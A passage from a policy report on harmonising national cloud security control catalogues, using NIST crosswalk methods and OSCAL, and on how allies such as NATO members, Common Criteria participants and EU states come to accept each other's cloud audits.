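The Chinese-owned firm fails at level 1 despite its certificates. Because of China's rules on reporting flaws to the government, it could not give the guarantee that the EU text requires. The clause covers the risk that a government could learn of a weakness in the ministry's cloud and use it before anyone repairs it. ITIF's criteria would also count heavily against the firm, but the ministry would decide how much the firm's strong technical controls should offset the lack of independent courts in China. A private company in the Netherlands could still buy the service. Whether a Dutch hospital or power company could do so may depend on the Cybersecurity Act revision and on whether the Commission uses it to list China.

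## Turning national lists into one catalogue

Governments will probably keep disagreeing about who may own a cloud provider, but their technical requirements are easier to combine because the national lists already cover many of the same subjects. Someone still has to identify which requirements match, which are only similar, and which exist in only one country.

### Why control counts mislead

The lists differ widely in length. In April 2024, ITIF counted 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27001, 121 in Germany's C5, 837 in Australia's IRAP and 1,157 in Japan's ISMAP. These counts depend heavily on how finely each list divides its requirements, so Japan's list does not necessarily demand twelve times as much of a provider as ISO's. For example, NIST SP 800-53 treats incident reporting (IR-6) as one control, but counting its two parts and three enhancements separately would give five.

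The number of requirements in even a single standard depends on the edition and on what is counted. The *Multi-Tiered Cloud Security Standard for Singapore (MTCS SS) Gap Analysis Report* (2014), by Singapore's Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), counts 254 clauses in the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. Only 114 of them are security controls from Annex A, the part ITIF counted. The other 140 describe how a company should manage its security, for instance by holding internal audits. The 2022 edition has only 93 controls in Annex A, mainly because ISO merged old ones. Some of the 93 are new, and the shorter list is no easier to meet.

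Counts also go out of date. C5 grew from 121 criteria to 168 in April 2026. ITIF's figures of 325 and 421 for FedRAMP's Moderate and High baselines predate a 2023 update that changed them to 323 and 410. Its figure of 25 for the Low baseline is almost certainly a misprint for 125, since that baseline takes seven controls from the incident response family alone and SP 800-53 has 20 families.

### Comparing two lists

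Many of the crosswalks that match one list to another record only that two controls are related, so a provider still has to read both to find out whether meeting one is enough for the other. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, set out NIST's method for making more informative ones. Adapted to national cloud catalogues, it would go roughly like this:

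1. Write down what the crosswalk is for, who will use it and how thorough it needs to be. A provider planning a second audit needs more detail than an official looking for background reading.
2. Split each control into single requirements that an assessor could test separately.
3. Label the relationship between each pair of requirements.
4. Record any values that fill the blanks, such as time limits.
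5. Have other experts check the labels, and settle disagreements.

NIST's method has no separate step for the values that fill the blanks in controls. Scarfone and colleagues also warn against splitting documents too finely, because mapping 1,000 detailed items may take far more time than the result is worth. The extra work seems justified for allied governments, because an assessor tests an exact duty with an exact value.

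NIST uses five labels. The examples in this table are invented, and they compare what each control asks for.

| Label | Control A | Control B | What a provider that meets A must still do for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Two people approve each download of model weights | Each download of model weights needs two approvers | Nothing |
| A is a subset of B | Log administrators' access | Log administrators' access and review the logs monthly | Review the logs |
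| A is a superset of B | Encrypt stored data and backups | Encrypt backups | Nothing |
| A intersects with B | Report data thefts and outages | Report data thefts and ransom payments | Report ransom payments |
| No relationship | Install fire alarms | Vet new staff | Everything |

A label such as "subset" or "superset" can mislead if the mapper doesn't explain whether it compares the controls' wording or their results. In an example from NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer*, one control requires a provider to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and another requires TLS version 1.2 or above. The general control is a subset of the specific one in wording, because the specific one asks for the same thing and more. But it is a superset in results, because four versions of TLS satisfy it and only two satisfy the specific one. Someone who thought the "superset" label described the wording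 would wrongly conclude that a provider running TLS 1.0 also met the specific control.

Allied governments would therefore have to choose one convention for comparing controls and use it throughout. Comparing results is more useful for audits, since the aim is to find out whether every system that passes one control would also pass the other. NIST considers comparing wording the best method for automation, so the comparison governments most need is harder to automate.

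Experts will disagree about some labels. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has a sentence about managing the identities of "users", and its Privacy Framework has almost the same sentence about "individuals". NIST labelled the two sentences as equal in meaning, but Scarfone and colleagues point out that the label would change if one word covered more people than the other. Both documents are in English and come from one agency, whereas a crosswalk between C5 and ISMAP would also depend on the translation from Japanese.

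Scarfone and colleagues recommend showing a sample of the labels to other experts early on, partly to limit individual bias. Governments should go further when a label could excuse a provider from a test. Two experts from different countries could label each pair independently, and a third could decide where they disagree. If the third expert is unsure, the safer choice would be the label that leaves the provider with more to do.

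Comparing each of C5's 168 criteria with each of ISMAP's 1,157 controls would mean checking 194,376 pairs. Mappers avoid most of these comparisons by matching broad subjects first, as Singapore did, and comparing individual requirements only within a subject.

Language models could do much of the drafting. Scarfone and colleagues wrote in 2024 that mapping ordinary prose requires human interpretation, but experts can correct a draft much faster than they can write one. NIST's *OSCAL Blog Posts* reports that the company ASSYST demonstrated AI software for a related task at a June 2026 workshop. The software reads an organisation's account of its controls and looks for gaps.

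Before relying on a model for a crosswalk, governments could test it on pairs that experts have already labelled. They should separately count mistakes that would let a provider skip a requirement, since these are the most harmful. Experts could then check every label that spares a provider work, and only a sample of the others.

### OSCAL, a format that software can read

Most crosswalks are tables in long documents, which are tedious to search and update. NIST's alternative is the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a free format that lets software process security documents. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) compares it to the shipping container, whose standard sizes meant that ports no longer had to handle every cargo differently.

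OSCAL has separate file types for a catalogue, a baseline, a provider's security plan and an assessor's results. Because every control has a fixed identifier, software can trace a requirement from the catalogue to the test that checked it. NIST already publishes SP 800-53 and its baselines and assessment procedures in this format.

Researchers at IBM did much of the early work on the file type for crosswalks, which was still in development in December 2025, according to Iorga and Nguyen. It is now part of OSCAL. Each entry gives the two controls, the label and the method of comparison. The crosswalk's author can also add a confidence score and a list of controls that have no match.

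*Collaborative Maturation of OSCAL Models* (Banghart, 2025) shows how a company that already complies with SP 800-53 might use such a file to meet PCI DSS, the security standard for handling payment cards. The company marks each PCI DSS control as fully covered, partly covered or not covered by what it already does, and writes new checks only for those that aren't fully covered. The assessor then tests the SP 800-53 controls and the remaining PCI DSS controls, instead of starting again. A FedRAMP provider could prepare for a C5 audit in the same way.

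The saving depends on how accurate the labels are. OSCAL makes a crosswalk easier to share and process, but software will apply a label even if it is wrong. A file alone doesn't show how complete the mapping is, so NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.0 XML Format Reference* warns that "no inferences should be made based on what is not mapped". A government that finds no German match for an American control should check before concluding that Germany has no such requirement.

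### Measuring coverage in both directions

Once a crosswalk exists, its labels can be turned into a single figure:

Coverage of list B by list A = (requirements in B that A fully covers + partial credit for those it partly covers) ÷ all requirements in B

NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index* defines coverage in much the same way, but doesn't specify how much a partial match counts. By default, coverage is an estimate with "no strict formula". The same 80% figure in two crosswalks may therefore come from different ways of counting partial matches.

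Coverage also depends on which list is being covered. Suppose list A has 10 requirements, and list B has the same 10 plus another 30. B covers 100% of A, but A covers only 25% of B, because the 10 shared requirements are divided by 10 in the first case and by 40 in the second.

The difference can be large in practice, as it was in Singapore. The country's cloud standard, Multi-Tier Cloud Security (MTCS), has three levels, with Level 3 the strictest. In 2014 the Infocomm Development Authority (IDA) measured how much of ISO/IEC 27001 was already in MTCS. Its successor, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), measured how much of MTCS was in ISO/IEC 27001 in its *Multi-Tiered Cloud Security Standard for Singapore (MTCS SS) Gap Analysis Report* (2020). Both agencies used the 2013 edition of the ISO standard.

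| MTCS level | ISO clauses that MTCS fully includes (2014) | MTCS clauses that ISO fully includes (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 of 254 (87%) | 114 of 297 (38%) |
| 2 | 228 of 254 (90%) | 147 of 450 (33%) |
| 3 | 230 of 254 (91%) | 156 of 538 (29%) |

A provider with an MTCS certificate therefore had little left to do for ISO/IEC 27001, while one that started with ISO/IEC 27001 still had most of the work for MTCS to do. The two columns aren't strictly comparable because Singapore revised MTCS in between, but the revision alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The higher MTCS levels add clauses, so they cover slightly more of ISO/IEC 27001, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers less of them.

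Other pairs of national lists may not reach 87% overlap, because Singapore built MTCS on the 2005 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 and so much of the overlap existed from the start. IDA attributes most of the gaps to changes ISO made in 2013. Of the 24 gaps that remained at every MTCS level, 13 concerned internal audits and management reviews, which matter less to most customers than whether the provider encrypts their data.

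An average can also hide a serious gap in one subject. MTCS Level 1 fully included all seven of ISO's controls on incident management, but ISO fully included none of the 17 MTCS clauses on the subject. ISO has two broad controls on cryptography and fully included none of the 14 MTCS Level 1 clauses on encryption. A government should look at coverage by subject and not let a high score on staff training make up for a low one on encryption.

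Singapore sorted the gaps by how much money or effort a provider would need to close them, which NIST's labels don't do. A clause is "incremental" if a provider can meet it by improving something it already does, at little expense, and "new" if it may need significant money or effort. Of the 17 incident clauses, IMDA classed seven as incremental and ten as new. This information would be useful to companies in any crosswalk. Giving each incremental clause half a point would raise Level 1 coverage from 87% to 93% in one direction and from 38% to 46% in the other.

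### Why one catalogue is better than many crosswalks

Governments need fewer crosswalks if they map each national scheme to one common catalogue instead of to every other scheme. With eight schemes, a common catalogue takes eight crosswalks, and a change to one scheme affects only one of them. Mapping the schemes directly to each other takes 28, and experts have to redo seven each time one scheme changes. The number of direct crosswalks also grows quickly as schemes are added.

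Mapping national lists to each other through a common catalogue loses information unless the catalogue's requirements are small and precise. If a French control and a Japanese control are both equal to the same catalogue entry, they are equal to each other. But if each only partly overlaps with the entry, they might share most of their content or none of it, and an expert would have to compare them directly. The catalogue's drafters should therefore split broad controls wherever national lists divide them differently.

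ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has already built something similar, an online tool that mapped certification schemes to a single list of security objectives. Customers could choose the objectives they cared about and see which schemes covered them, or print a checklist for suppliers.

The European Commission's *Certification Schemes for Cloud Computing* (2018) then examined the schemes in more detail and why providers weren't getting certified. DIGITALEUROPE (2019), an industry association, reports that the researchers analysed 150 survey responses and held a workshop with 85 participants. Their comparison grid showed whether each scheme covered each type of control fully, partly or not at all. Tecnalia's *The European Commission has qualified our study on cloud certification as innovative* (2018), a news item from the research centre involved, reports that certification was very fragmented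 and that the schemes' coverage differed.

ITIF cites the Commission's grid as a model for its own proposal. Such a grid is good for finding gaps, but a provider can't tell from "partly covered" what is missing. Six years after the study, Europe's internal market commissioner was still complaining about fragmented national schemes. ENISA's tool helped customers compare the schemes, but no government had to rewrite its requirements to match the common list.

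The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes mappings between its general cloud matrix and other standards. Singapore contributed one in IDA's *Gap Analysis for Cross Certification from MTCS SS to CSA STAR*, which covers the alliance's certification programme. NIST's National Online Informative References Program collects mappings from outside experts and lets users compare them in one place. Each mapping links a NIST document to another standard, which can be of any origin. A common catalogue could start from these collections, but its drafters would have to recheck any mapping that records only a loose relationship.

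### One incident-reporting control from four sets of rules

Incident reporting is a hard test of whether one text can cover different national requirements. This example uses four sets of rules: FedRAMP's rules for a Class C provider, the EU's NIS2 directive, Australia's critical infrastructure law and the proposed American rule under CIRCIA.

The first step is to split combined requirements into separate controls, because a provider can meet one requirement and miss another. IR-6 combines an internal report with an external one, and FedRAMP and NIS2 add updates and a final report. Each of these should become its own control. This example covers only the first report to an outside authority.

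IR-6 can't serve as the common text without a change. Its blank for a time limit applies to the staff's internal report, while the duty to inform authorities has no time limit at all. A common control could read:

> When [event] occurs, the provider must send a first report to [recipient] within [time limit] of [starting point].

Each government would then fill in the four blanks.

| Blank | FedRAMP, Class C | NIS2 | Australia | CIRCIA (proposed) |
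|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Likely harm to the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, rated N3 or above | Significant incident, as EU rules define it | Material disruption of essential services | Substantial cyber incident |
| Recipient | FedRAMP and affected agencies | Authority in the provider's main EU country | Australian Signals Directorate | CISA |
| Time limit | 1 hour | 24 hours | 12 hours | 72 hours |
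| Starting point | Provider decides that the incident is reportable | Provider is reasonably certain that it happened | Provider becomes aware of it | Provider reasonably believes that it happened |

Milder incidents would need further entries with their own time limits, as under FedRAMP's lower ratings or Australia's 72-hour rule.

Before the merger, a mapper would have to label most of these pairs "intersects", and a provider would learn very little from that label. All four governments use the same sentence after the merger, and the table shows exactly where they differ.

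The starting point needs its own blank because it can affect the deadline more than the time limit does. Suppose a provider becomes aware of an incident at 09:00 on Monday, then takes 24 hours to decide that it is reportable to FedRAMP. Its Australian report is due at 21:00 on Monday, 12 hours after it became aware. FedRAMP's one-hour limit starts only when the provider makes its decision, so that report isn't due until 10:00 on Tuesday, if FedRAMP accepts that the decision was prompt.

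A provider can fill the blank for time limits with the strictest value, because a report sent within one hour also meets a 12-hour limit with the same starting point. Recipients can't be handled this way, since a provider that told American agencies about every incident affecting an Australian hospital would be disclosing a customer's problems to a foreign government for no good reason. Each requirement therefore has to specify the event and the recipient together, so that each authority is told only about the incidents that concern it.

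Events are the hardest blank to standardise, because software can compare two numbers but can't determine whether a "material disruption" is also a "significant incident". The catalogue could offer a menu of precisely worded events, such as the theft of a customer's stored data or an outage longer than a set number of minutes. Each government would choose from the menu and fill in the numbers. Existing laws may not match these events exactly, so governments would also need a way to add their own. A country that relied mainly on its own events would gain little from the common sentence.

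Assessors would benefit too. An assessor could read the provider's past reports and run a drill against the shortest deadline, then record separately whether the provider contacted the right authority in each country.

Many other controls should be easier to merge, because requirements such as encrypting stored data or testing backups don't depend on which authority a country has set up. But a blank in the shared wording may still hide a real disagreement. South Korea, for example, insists on Korean encryption methods, and a common sentence about encryption would make that difference easier to see without resolving it.

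### Who would keep the catalogue

ITIF does not say who would compile the catalogue. For wider discussions about trusted clouds, it suggests the OECD secretariat for Data Free Flow with Trust, an initiative Japan launched in 2019 to help data move between countries. ITIF considers this secretariat the only realistic venue at the moment, because the G7 supports it and a small group should agree more easily than the United Nations.

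The OECD has experience comparing national policies, but a control catalogue needs engineers who can revise it when attackers find a new method. Singapore and India, which ITIF wants to include, also aren't OECD members. The OECD secretariat could organise the talks and commission the first comparisons without being responsible for every technical change.

ISO and IEC already write international security standards, and ITIF stresses that their procedures prevent any one company from dominating the result. In 2023, ISO and IEC began work on a standard for trustworthiness in cloud computing. But their process is slow, with editions of ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005, 2013 and 2022. They also sell most of their standards, which makes it harder to publish their text as free files that any software can use.

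China also takes part in ISO. This matters less for technical controls than it might seem, because anyone can read a proposed control and judge whether it is sound. According to IMDA, Singapore's working group on the 2020 revision of MTCS included experts from Alibaba's cloud business as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Allied governments could accept comments from everyone but keep the final vote for themselves.

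NIST could start soonest because it already has a catalogue, a format for publishing it (OSCAL) and staff who maintain both. Anyone can adapt the catalogue's text for free, as Canada did with a related text. Iorga and Nguyen report that the governments of Australia and Singapore support OSCAL. The OSCAL Foundation, an industry-led non-profit, has worked on the format since January 2025.

NIST answers to the American government, which is a difficulty for a shared catalogue. The executive order that made it rename its AI overlays didn't alter any control, but other countries would be reluctant to let an American president's orders change the wording of their own security rules. NIST also keeps final authority over OSCAL, although Iorga and Nguyen say it adopts changes only after the community has reviewed them.

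A new international body would avoid dependence on any one country, but governments would have to negotiate its budget, staff and voting rules before it could write anything. A small joint board with one vote per government would provide most of the same benefit. The board could take SP 800-53 as its first draft, add requirements from C5, ISMAP and other lists, and publish the result in OSCAL. NIST would supply technical help without controlling the outcome. If the United States later withdrew, the other members could continue the work from the same public files.

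### Keeping it up to date

Catalogues have to change as technology does, but every change can break references to the old text in laws, contracts and crosswalks. To limit the damage, the board should give each requirement a permanent identifier and never reuse it, even after deleting the requirement. The board should also distinguish corrections that don't affect the meaning from changes that require new tests, so that providers know which ones to act on.

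Crosswalks go out of date quickly. IMDA published its comparison of MTCS with the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 in October 2020, and ISO replaced that edition two years later. When the board changes an entry, software could use the OSCAL files to list every national requirement linked to it, and experts would need to recheck only those. A new version of OSCAL would usually cause less trouble. According to NIST, the latest release, version 1.2.3, fixed security problems and updated supporting software without changing any of the file types.

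For new controls, the board could borrow the procedure that Banghart describes for OSCAL. Someone with a practical need builds an extension, shows it to other users and helps them test it, and NIST decides on it only after the users broadly agree. One country could test a control on confidential computing with its own providers, then offer it to the others with the test results. This would be slower than adopting new controls at once, but it would keep the catalogue free of controls that nobody knows how to assess.

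The board should be able to issue urgent revisions within days and hold the full discussion afterwards, for example if researchers broke a widely used encryption method. Ordinary revisions could come once a year, with time for providers to adapt, such as the roughly 14 months Germany allowed for C5:2026.

Governments would adopt new versions at different speeds, because some would have to amend a regulation first. If Japan used the 2028 catalogue while France still used the 2026 one, a provider would again face two texts for the same requirement. The board couldn't force a parliament to act faster, but it could set an end date for each old version. It could also publish which version and values each member uses, so that providers could at least see which text applied in each country.

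## How one country comes to accept another's certificate

With a common catalogue, an Australian auditor and a Japanese ministry could refer to the same requirement by the same number. The ministry could still refuse to rely on the auditor's report, possibly for good reasons. Sharing controls is one of four steps towards accepting a foreign certificate, and allied governments have often taken only one or two.

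### Four separate steps

Suppose an Australian assessor has audited a cloud provider's rule that two people must approve every download of model weights. A Japanese ministry wants to host its own model with that provider without paying for a second audit.

Before Japan can accept an Australian certificate, the two countries need to require the same control. If Japan's version also covers backup copies, the Australian assessor has checked less than Japan requires. A crosswalk, which matches each control in one country's catalogue to its counterpart in the other's, would show that gap.

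They also need the same test methods. The Australian assessor may have read a sample of past approvals, while the ministry expects someone to attempt a download with only one approver. Even closely related audit standards differ on which failures an auditor may disregard. GCSB's *Independent Assurance Reports* (2025), a chapter of the New Zealand signals intelligence agency's security manual, compares the international standard for auditing service companies with an American one that has since been replaced. If one sampled approval lacked a second name, an auditor could set it aside as unrepresentative under the international standard but not under the American one.

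Next, the ministry has to trust the assessor, which may be a firm it knows nothing about. The provider pays the assessor, and Australian officials supervise it. If some countries supervise assessors less strictly, providers can seek easier certificates there, a practice EU law calls "certification shopping".

In the last step, legal acceptance, Japanese law or policy lets the ministry count the Australian result. In a weak form, the ministry may treat the audit as evidence in its own assessment, while in a strong form the Australian certificate replaces the Japanese one. Neither form obliges the ministry to use the provider.

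### The Common Criteria arrangement

The Common Criteria, the international standard for testing security products, have the most developed system of mutual recognition. It rests on an arrangement among governments that dates from 2000 and was given a new text in 2014. The arrangement had 36 participants in August 2025, according to Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Some run bodies that issue certificates (18 did in March 2023), while the others only accept them.

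A country that wants to issue certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement has to let existing members inspect its certification body. The Arrangement's *Management Committee Operating Procedures* describe a "shadow" certification, in which a visiting team spends two weeks at the new body, reviews at least two of its evaluations, and can interview the people who worked on them. The team checks whether the body's work is technically competent so that members don't have to repeat each evaluation.

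Countries can build trust with fewer visits by sharing inspection findings. Eight countries would need 56 visits if each inspected the other seven, but only eight if all members relied on one team's findings about each country.

Members also limit what they must recognise. The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels, and the 2000 arrangement covered the first four. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that the 2014 text covers only the first two, plus checks on how the maker repairs flaws. The 2014 text also covers certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, a shared set of requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall. If France certifies a product at level 5, other members therefore have to recognise only the work up to level 2, unless they have a separate agreement.

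The lower ceiling makes sense because evaluations at level 4 depend more on the laboratory's skill. At level 2, a laboratory mainly tests the product and studies an outline of its design, while at level 4 it also examines source code. The shared profiles address the same problem with test instructions that leave less to each laboratory's judgement.

Two close allies have stopped issuing certificates. Britain stopped in 2019, when its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that testing individual products was becoming less relevant and that few British companies wanted it. New Zealand, which had shared a certification body with Australia, followed in October 2021. Both still recognise other members' certificates, and Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus joined in 2025 to recognise certificates without issuing them. A smaller ally could join a cloud arrangement in the same way, without building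 its own certification scheme, though the arrangement would still need enough members willing to run one.

A Common Criteria certificate is a poor fit for clouds because it applies only to the version tested, and cloud software changes constantly. CCitC, a group of certification bodies, laboratories and vendors, released its first guidance on cloud evaluations in February 2024 and a revised version in March 2025.

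Applus+ Laboratories' *Common Criteria Certification for Cloud Services* describes an evaluation that used a profile for mobile device management software. The profile mentioned cloud environments but contained no security requirements or tests specific to them, which made it harder to show that the product conformed exactly. The American certification body acknowledged that some of the problems needed more analysis. Better guidance should help with products that run in a cloud, such as a key manager, but a product certificate still wouldn't cover the provider's staff, buildings and daily operations.

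### Australian assessments in New Zealand

New Zealand uses Australian cloud assessments as evidence but still makes its own decision, even though the two countries share intelligence and worked together for years on product certification.

New Zealand's security manual lists Australian cloud certification as a source of assurance, along with SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP. It warns that the Australian and New Zealand manuals differ in detail and have different legal foundations. Australian certification also does not cover legal, financial or privacy risks, which Australian agencies have to examine themselves.

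Another chapter of the manual, GCSB's *Governance, Risk Assessment & Assurance* (2025), requires every agency to assess the risks of each public cloud service before using it. The agency remains responsible for those risks even if the provider operates the controls. It must also get assurance that the provider keeps tenants separate. Regardless of how good a foreign audit is, the agency may not put information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above in a public cloud.

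According to Digital.govt.nz, the New Zealand government's digital guidance site, agencies can take a provider's answers from its audit reports or from other government organisations' earlier assessments. New Zealand has its own certification for data centres, however. GCDO's *Public Cloud Data Centre Certification initiative advances with next certification* reports that the government's digital office certified two regions run by the local company TEAM IM, with attention to governance and to physical and personnel security.

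Australia's own rules partly explain this. The Australian Signals Directorate stopped certifying cloud services in 2020, although New Zealand's manual still described that certification in November 2025. Australian agencies now rely on reports from IRAP assessors. Macquarie Technology Group's *IRAP and Cloud Security in Australia* (2026), a guide from a company that sells cloud services, stresses that an IRAP assessment is not a government certification. New Zealand therefore has no Australian government certificate to recognise. A New Zealand agency that reads an IRAP report and then makes its own decision is doing much the same as an Australian agency.

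This arrangement saves some work without requiring a treaty, and either country can change its rules at any time. Its weakness is that each agency must decide how far an Australian finding meets a New Zealand requirement. Large agencies may do this well, but small ones may repeat the assessment or accept the report without reading it closely.

### The Franco-German label

In December 2016, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, announced a joint label called European Secure Cloud, or ESCloud. A provider could qualify through either France's SecNumCloud or Germany's C5, as long as it also met a common core of rules. Each agency gave the other's scheme a degree of trust while keeping its own way of checking.

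ESCloud gradually fell out of use, and the two agencies turned to an EU-wide scheme. Today, neither a C5 report nor SecNumCloud status earns a provider the other. The label was hard to structure from the start because ANSSI decides whether a service qualifies for SecNumCloud, while C5 produces an auditor's report that customers interpret for themselves. Buyers also had little reason to ask for the label, since French and German rules still referred to the national schemes. The two countries' requirements diverged further in 2022, when France added ownership limits to SecNumCloud.

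The same agencies had more success with products. ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement* provides for mutual recognition of Germany's BSZ certificates and France's CSPN certificates. In both schemes, a laboratory has a fixed time to test a product and try to break it, which makes the results easier to compare than a C5 report and a SecNumCloud qualification. The agreement also covers new participants, disagreements and withdrawal. A cloud agreement would need to cover them too, because otherwise one disputed audit could leave participants unsure whether other audits were still recognised.

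### NATO's approval of AWS

In September 2026, AWS announced that NATO had approved its services for information marked NATO Restricted in every member state. Kelly (2026), in *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*, reports that AWS is the first of the largest cloud companies to get this approval. The public details come mainly from AWS. NATO Restricted is the lowest of the alliance's four classification levels, so the approval doesn't cover its most sensitive information.

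Stanciuc (2026), in *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*, explains how it happened:

1. AWS documented how it complied with D32, NATO's technical directive on handling NATO Restricted information in public clouds.
2. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (CCN) assessed the services against that directive.
3. NATO approved the Spanish findings and made them available to all its members.
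4. Each member can now use those findings when it decides whether to accredit its own systems.

One country's agency therefore did the technical work for an alliance of 32 countries. AWS says customers can build systems for NATO Restricted data in any of its 15 regions in member countries, including seven in mainland Europe.

AWS already held Spain's ENS certificate at the highest level, and the CCN had listed 28 of its security services and features in a catalogue of approved products. In the same process, Spanish authorities cleared the company's data centres in Aragón for Spain's equivalent of NATO Restricted, which required a security evaluation of the buildings. A government that wants to use a cloud region in another country would be wise to ask who inspected the data centres there, and how thoroughly.

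The approval covers only the provider's side of shared responsibility, so an organisation that builds a system on AWS still has to get that system accredited. NATO leaves accreditation at this level to member governments and to its own communications agency, the NCIA, so Poland or Canada can still ask for more evidence or refuse. AWS says the common assessment will make national accreditation faster and cheaper. That is plausible, but how much time it saves won't be clear until several governments have used it.

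Without a common assessment, allies can examine the same company separately for the same kind of data. Portugal has certified AWS at its national equivalent of NATO Restricted. AWS says the certification covers 66 services in its EU regions and uses SP 800-53 and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. Portugal and Spain reached a similar conclusion by different methods. NATO's directive gives the next assessor one list to use, and NATO's approval process gives other members a reason to read the result.

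NATO also avoided an argument about what makes a cloud sovereign. *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* (Jarnecki, 2025), a paper that AWS supported, found no unified definition of "sovereign cloud" across either the EU or NATO. Since the United States is a member, the alliance could approve an American provider without agreeing on a definition. It can still limit suppliers when it buys. For example, NCIA's *Commercial Cloud Service Provider Marketplace* (2026), a notice about a planned purchasing system, invites competition among eligible vendors from participating nations.

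### The EU's cloud certificate

The European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS) is meant to go much further than the other cases. Under the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, a certificate issued under an EU scheme in one member state counts in all of them. When an EU scheme begins to apply, national schemes for the same services lose their effect, although certificates already issued remain valid until they expire. A country can keep a conflicting scheme only in exceptional cases, for reasons of national cybersecurity.

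*EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025) traces how the scheme stalled. The European Commission asked ENISA to draft it in December 2019, and ENISA published the first version a year later, with three levels: basic, substantial and high. Certificates would be voluntary, last three years and be renewable. Providers would have to disclose where they kept data and which law applied, but they could keep the data anywhere.

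By contrast, ENISA's May 2023 draft split the high assurance level in two and reserved the upper half for services whose failure could endanger public order, lives or valuable intellectual property. To qualify, a provider would need its global headquarters in the EU and could not be under foreign control. It would also have to take technical measures to prevent itself from complying with investigators' requests that had no basis in EU or member state law.

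The lower half of the high level was less strict. It let staff outside the EU see customers' data if a vetted employee in the EU supervised them. This arrangement resembles Microsoft's digital escorts and could have had the same weakness.

| Draft | Levels | Where the provider may keep data | Foreign control | Contract law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Basic, substantial, high | Anywhere, if disclosed | Allowed | Any, if disclosed |
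| May 2023 | The same, with high split in two | Only in the EU at the top level; the level below must offer an EU-only option | Prohibited at the top level | An EU country's |
| March 2024 | Basic, substantial, high | Anywhere, if disclosed | Allowed | An EU country's |

France led the governments that wanted ownership rules, with support from Italy and Spain. The Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were among the opponents, who worried about losing access to American services and turning a security certificate into a trade barrier. France had a particular reason to want the rules, because an EU scheme without them could have displaced SecNumCloud, which has them. Automatic recognition raised the stakes of every disagreement about content, because France would have to accept a weak EU certificate, whereas it could ignore a weak foreign label.

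The adoption procedure helped prolong the dispute. ENISA drafts the scheme, but the Commission adopts it after a committee of member states gives its opinion, and governments can block a text they strongly oppose. ENISA removed the ownership and location rules in March 2024. Eckhardt and Hoffmann wrote in April 2025 that officials had since discussed restoring them, though this had come to seem unlikely.

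The Commission adopted the EU's certification scheme for ordinary technology products in January 2024, under the same 2019 law. That scheme builds on the Common Criteria. It drew on years of shared testing and faced no comparable dispute about who could own the manufacturer.

The Commission's January 2026 proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act tries to remove the obstacle. According to the research company Cullen International, certification schemes would address only technical risks and would remain voluntary unless another law made them compulsory. Separate rules on high-risk suppliers would cover ownership and foreign control, as would the assurance levels in the cloud act proposed in June. A public buyer could require both an EU security certificate and a particular assurance level, but providers could get the certificate regardless of who owned them.

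*EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification* (2025), by the industry association Eurosmart, argued for changing the law so that schemes could include non-technical requirements, with a "High+" level for clouds. A single certificate would be simpler for buyers, who might otherwise assume that a "high" rating protects them from foreign court orders. But keeping technical and non-technical requirements separate still seems better for cooperation beyond the EU. Japan might accept a European finding about encryption, but it has no reason to adopt a rule that a provider's headquarters must be in Europe.

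The January proposal would also require new schemes to be ready within 12 months of the Commission's request. That deadline alone would not have prevented the cloud scheme's delay, since ENISA produced its first draft in about a year and the long delay came afterwards, with the final draft still pending in early 2026. The cloud act sensibly accepts national certificates in the meantime, but this reduces the pressure to finish the EU scheme.

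### When allies accept an audit

The table compares how far each case got. An entry in the last column means that a government accepts the result, not that it must use the provider.

| Case | Same controls | Same test methods | Trust in the foreign assessor | Legal acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Yes, for products with a shared profile | Largely | Yes, after members inspect the certification body | Yes, up to the ceiling |
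| Australian assessments in New Zealand | In part | No | Each agency decides | As evidence only |
| ESCloud | A common core | No | Each agency relied on the other's scheme | A label that buyers could ignore |
| NATO's approval of AWS | Yes | One assessor did the work | Yes, through NATO's approval | In part; members still accredit their own systems |
| EUCS | In draft | In draft | Planned | Automatic across the EU, if adopted |

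Governments are most willing to accept an ally's audit when a mistake would do limited harm. The Common Criteria ceiling and NATO's choice of its lowest classification both reflect this. A cloud arrangement would probably have to start with low- and moderate-risk services, even though the most valuable model weights would then need further national checks. Governments could raise the limit after comparing a few years of audits with the incidents that followed.

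Trust in assessors needs evidence too, and the Common Criteria visits are a good model. Sending three people on a two-week visit to each of eight countries would take 48 person-weeks, or about a year of one person's work, not counting preparation and travel. Visits might need to be longer for clouds, which are more complicated than most products. The visitors should also speak to the assessors in private, because doubts about Microsoft's GCC High reportedly never reached the official report on it.

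Disagreements about ownership are less damaging when governments handle them outside the audit. A Common Criteria certificate doesn't depend on who owns the product's maker, and a country can recognise it while still banning that maker from its networks. In the EUCS, 27 countries had to settle both questions in one document, so the dispute over ownership also delayed the requirements on which they mostly agreed.

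It also helps if the allies have some data in common. NATO can issue one directive because the information belongs to the alliance and every member has to protect it. Japan, South Korea and Australia aren't members, and no equivalent body can set data rules for all the countries ITIF has in mind. These governments could begin with the sensitive information they already exchange under security agreements, since each has an interest in how the others store it.

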